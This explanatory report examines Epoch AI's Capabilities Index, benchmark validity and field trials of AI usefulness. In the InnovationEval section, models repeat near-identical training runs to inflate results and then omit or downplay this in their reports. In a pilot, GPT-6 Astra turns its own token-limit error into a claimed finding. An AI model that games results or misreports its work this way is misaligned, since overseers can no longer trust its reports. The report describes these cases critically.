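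The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch now fits the general index with a Bayesian model and uses least squares only for specialised versions of the index. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the scores to narrow it. It still estimates a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, but it gives a range of possible values for each.

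### Adjusted scores and the current ranking

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Another Epoch page still gives a count of 41 benchmarks, but the list of 59 comes directly from the index's settings, so it is more reliable. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU.

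Before fitting, Epoch adjusts scores for guessing. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also adjusts for known errors in benchmarks. The old version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%, so Epoch treats 57% as a perfect score and counts a raw score of 40% as 70%. This assumes that models never got credit for a faulty problem, which probably makes their adjusted scores too high. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems in that version at least once, which would be every sound problem if the assumption were true.

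If Epoch has tested a model at several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the model's highest score on each benchmark. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included, and Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. Two newer models have since taken the top places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

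Small leads on the index mean little. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and three other models were within 1.5 points. Some of that uncertainty is probably about the size of a point on the scale, which affects all the top models alike, so their order is a little more certain than the intervals suggest. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index with new results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data, about a point less than in Lee's figures.

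### Links to time horizons and training compute

To give the scale a concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The fitted relation, in minutes, is

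time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR measured about 5 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. The relation implies that the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the 5 points in Epoch AI's rough guide.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

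The match is less impressive than 0.85 sounds, because both measures rise steadily with release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate strongly. Epoch has also added METR's time horizons to the 59 benchmarks, so future agreement between the two will partly reflect shared data. The comparison is also only between test results, so it doesn't show whether either measure predicts useful work.

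Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They measured how much capability extra computing power added within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. The range across the three families is 1 (no improvement) to 50, so the central estimate deserves little weight.

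### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Some researchers expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI does much of the research, and Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale would reveal it. Their method fits a line with one bend to the record scores over time and reports an acceleration if the slope at least doubles. In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would therefore multiply the odds that progress had accelerated by only about 2.6.

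In the real data, the rate of progress rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the threshold for an alarm.

Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, progress sped up on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. However, only 17 models set a record in those four years, and Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve.

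Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models such as o1, but the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, later than every date in that interval. The estimated date may be too early because the fitted line could bend but not jump, so it had to start climbing early to reach the higher scores in time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. The best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with a jump between them.

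The same report found an acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its results could easily fail to show an acceleration. But Epoch points out that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much, or at all.

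In the September 2026 data, the highest score among reasoning models has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Progress has therefore been faster since late 2024, but it has not kept accelerating. Extending the reasoning-model trend into September 2026 gives a score of 165 to 166, which is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's 166.

### Whether the units are equal

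A claim that progress has doubled makes sense only if a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and raising it from 27% to 88% takes three. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and would give different distances. The essay concedes that this hardly changes the overall picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

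Its more serious objection is that benchmarks and models develop together, because designers build new tests to separate the models of the day. If those tests covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, a slowdown could look like steady progress. The fit can distinguish a slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores show which model is better but not by how much. The essay therefore suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons could be a shared measurement artefact rather than independent evidence of faster progress.

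The objection is sound for the slopes. The record score never falls, so relabelling the scale could turn any bend in its trend into a straight line. But comparisons based only on the order of scores and on release dates don't depend on the units. In the September 2026 data, o1-mini has a score of 136.6, and no non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5 came out more than five months later. Allowing for error in the two scores, that is evidence of a jump in late 2024, but it can't show that progress afterwards was twice as fast.

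### One number for many skills

Models with the same ECI can have quite different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Burnham looked for the patterns that explain most of the variation in benchmark scores and found two main ones, general capability and a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

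Ho and colleagues reply that the single number still predicts most scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Epoch has added separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from that field's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Cybersecurity needed a separate fit with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

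These indexes show differences that matter when choosing a model. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The gap in mathematics that Burnham noticed may be closing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The indexes cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

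*BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 project from the American research institute Ai2, analyses individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks and allowed each result to depend on several abilities at once. Without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, it found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. Results on BBQ, a social bias test that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, depended more on reasoning than on safety.

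The reasoning tests grouped together, which gives some support to measuring capability with a single number. But Ai2 included only reasoning and safety benchmarks, so its analysis did not test Burnham's split between coding and vision.

### Weighting and targeting

The index uses one average score per benchmark, so its results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. This is a practical concern because FrontierMath enters the index as two benchmarks, Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. Fitting the model to individual questions would solve the problem, but many benchmarks publish only totals. Ho and colleagues used average scores so they could include more benchmarks, and suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks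 they trust more.

Developers can also train models to do well on the kinds of tests that the index includes. Ho and colleagues left out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, but this does not correct for tuning of the model itself. Epoch accepts that it may overestimate some models for this reason. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the best proprietary ones than they are.

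## Whether higher scores mean more useful AI

A high score means a model is useful for work only if the benchmark measures the skill it is named after and the model can use that skill on similar tasks outside the test. Those tasks also have to resemble what people do in their jobs, and people have to get more done when they use the model.

### What the tests contain

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no finite set of tasks can represent an ability as broad as "language understanding". They compared benchmarks meant to do this to a *Sesame Street* book's museum, which is supposed to hold everything in the world. They did not object to using these tests for narrower purposes.

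For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that lacked a clear or agreed definition, so two tests of "reasoning" may measure different things. Only 16% of the 445 came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. The review includes many benchmarks that developers rarely quote, so these percentages may not hold for the well-known ones.

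In 2025, Epoch examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web toolkit Django. Engineers who reviewed the tasks thought that about 90% would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. A high score therefore shows that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python code, which it may have seen in training. It is much weaker evidence that the model can design a software system.

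OSWorld is meant to test whether a model can operate an ordinary desktop computer. Epoch found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and could largely replace clicking with Python scripts in another 30%. A model that programs well but has little skill with graphical software could therefore do well on it. About 10% of the tasks also had serious errors.

Scores also usually leave out speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. That time difference may matter more to a user than the seven-point difference in score.

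### From the test to similar tasks

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham advised treating a score as evidence only about tasks like those in the test. GPQA Diamond, for example, could not show how much a working scientist would gain from AI. He added that coding agents have proved useful well beyond the tasks in public benchmarks, though perhaps only because companies train them on many more tasks than outsiders see.

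Adamczewski accepted this but asked what counts as a similar task. If someone had told him in 2020 that models would get half of the GPQA questions right, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark, in which case the disappointment will recur. Burnham replied that investment and revenue had grown enormously, so the scores had reflected something real. Revenue is decent evidence for that, but investment is weaker evidence because investors were partly betting on the scores.

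They also discussed GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. Adamczewski said that OpenAI had presented it as a leading indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics had not confirmed this. Burnham thought nobody should have expected them to. The model receives the documents it needs and produces another, whereas an employee has to find out what is wanted and who has the information.

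Even a modest extension of GDPval lowers scores considerably. Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI, compares models on the public benchmark and on its own extended version.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
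| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder tasks would lower every score, but they don't obviously explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. The change in rank could come from tuning for the public tasks or from a different mix of work in the new ones. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests overstate what models can do.

Moritz Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine, and has studied both their flaws and why they drove progress anyway. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, which set off the deep learning boom. ImageNet helped steer research in a productive direction even though, as Raji and colleagues point out, it was a poor measure of general visual understanding. The two positions are compatible, because a benchmark can be good for choosing between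 methods without showing how well the winning method will do on other tasks.

### MirrorCode and exact specifications

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes Adamczewski's program-rebuilding test, which Epoch built with METR. The model must rebuild a program without its source code, using the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch hides about a third of these tests so that a model can't pass by storing the answers. The model has no internet access, and its version is scored on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program.

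When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's makers said in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch's current leaderboard uses only the 15 larger programs and allows up to ten billion tokens per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the original paper.

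In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR roughly estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so they don't meet the benchmark's standard for a solved task, but the program works for most purposes.

These programs are all open source, so models have probably seen their source code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it, but failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

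The larger doubt is whether higher scores mean models are more useful for work with a vaguer goal. In MirrorCode, the original program defines exactly what the software should do. A model can run it, compare the outputs and see what is still missing, and Adamczewski thinks this is why models can keep making progress for so long. Most software projects have no finished copy to compare with, and the customer may not know what they want until they see something they dislike. A model can therefore be excellent at tasks like MirrorCode's and still build the wrong thing for a customer.

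A precise goal does not guarantee success either. Adamczewski was puzzled that models did not seem to be superhuman on every task in RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering that also has clear targets and frequent feedback. He next wants to see whether a model can speed up widely used software that experts have already worked hard to optimise, such as the compiler for the Rust programming language.

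### Which jobs the tests cover

Most occupations hardly appear in benchmarks. Mercor found adequate coverage of at least one task in only 208 of 923 US occupations. For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, *AI Agents for Human Work* reports that benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, the researchers matched benchmark tasks to work activities and skills, sampling roughly 300 tasks from most of the larger benchmarks. They assigned 8,622 examples to "computer and mathematical" occupations, far more than to office and administrative ones. An average score across such benchmarks therefore mostly reflects performance on software tasks.

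Some benchmark makers see no need to represent the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of a top model. Their GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to follow the best models, but the total score doesn't measure the share of all work those models could do. It can also mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work, since GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

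### Paid projects and research problems

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work by testing AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, many of them involving design, video or other media. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and count a success if a client would probably find it at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, while scoring about 85% on GPQA Diamond.

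The failures are no longer as dramatic as Burnham described on the podcast in 2026, when he gave the example of a request for a Superman logo that produced an unrecognisable blob. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These results give the ECI some support. Stewart reported that Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place on the index in October, and that Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. The order is the same on the freelance projects, though three models is a small sample. Still, when project scores were near zero in 2025, the rising general score gave little indication of when agents would start to finish real projects.

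A success rate of 41% also doesn't mean a client could hand over 41% of the work. The projects come with complete briefs, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client. Someone must also check which results are good enough. A person can judge a logo at a glance, but checking a long technical document could take as long as writing it.

For its third batch of problems in October 2026, First Proof, a non-profit run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems, each known to have a solution of at most 12 pages (First Proof, 2026). Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised written proofs for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that calls Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888.

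Only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of 10 for ProofCouncil. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores. A test that checks only the final answer, like the original FrontierMath, can't detect these faults, but a mathematician would have to fix them before publishing. They matter less to someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true.

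Only one system was built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and all of its answers had major errors. Reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model ten months earlier, whereas Epoch had found that open-weight models lagged by about four months on average across general benchmarks. One system and ten problems are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the result is consistent with Epoch's suspicion that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks.

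### Whether people get more done

In the best-known field trial of AI assistance, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old.

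METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI is useful, but it biases the experiment by excluding the tasks where AI helps most. Neither trial provides much evidence about the models of late 2026.

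METR also studied whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. METR adjusted its estimate to account for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written patches. Passing the tests therefore overstates the quality of a model's first draft. The models could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the study doesn't show how good the code would be after a round of comments.

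Test scores and practical results differ more sharply in biology. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of mid-2025, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. That summer, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let them use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

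Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit on its main measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate found that its success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. One likely reason for the contrast is that an expert who writes a test question has already picked out the details that matter, while a novice at the bench has to notice them, describe them to the model and then carry out the advice by hand.

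### Epoch's tests of real work

AI companies say they are building automated researchers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to this work are also getting harder to measure. Epoch's InnovationEval tests models on a whole research project. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

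On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and part of the gain came from repeating almost identical runs until one did well by chance. Owen and Bye corrected for both and put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It wrote in its working that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing. Sol's report left out its own repeats. Anyone using such research would have to check all of it, which takes away much of the saving.

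GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short of SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so the difficulty is partly in carrying out an idea, not only in having one. But SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, and many human researchers with the same computing time would also fail to match it. The early results also rest on a single paper.

The Epoch Automation Reports cover more ordinary work. They grew out of an experiment in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which Anson Ho gave AI agents several of his own tasks and they failed all of them. By October 2026 Epoch had tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's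 work.

When a model scores 65%, a person still has to find and repair the faults, and the requirements it misses tend to be the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a designer made a simple one. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In November, Hong tested the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the employee standard.

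Eleven tasks from one research organisation, judged by its own staff, are a narrow sample of office work. The average score could also stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the work, if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say that staff now partly automate that step.
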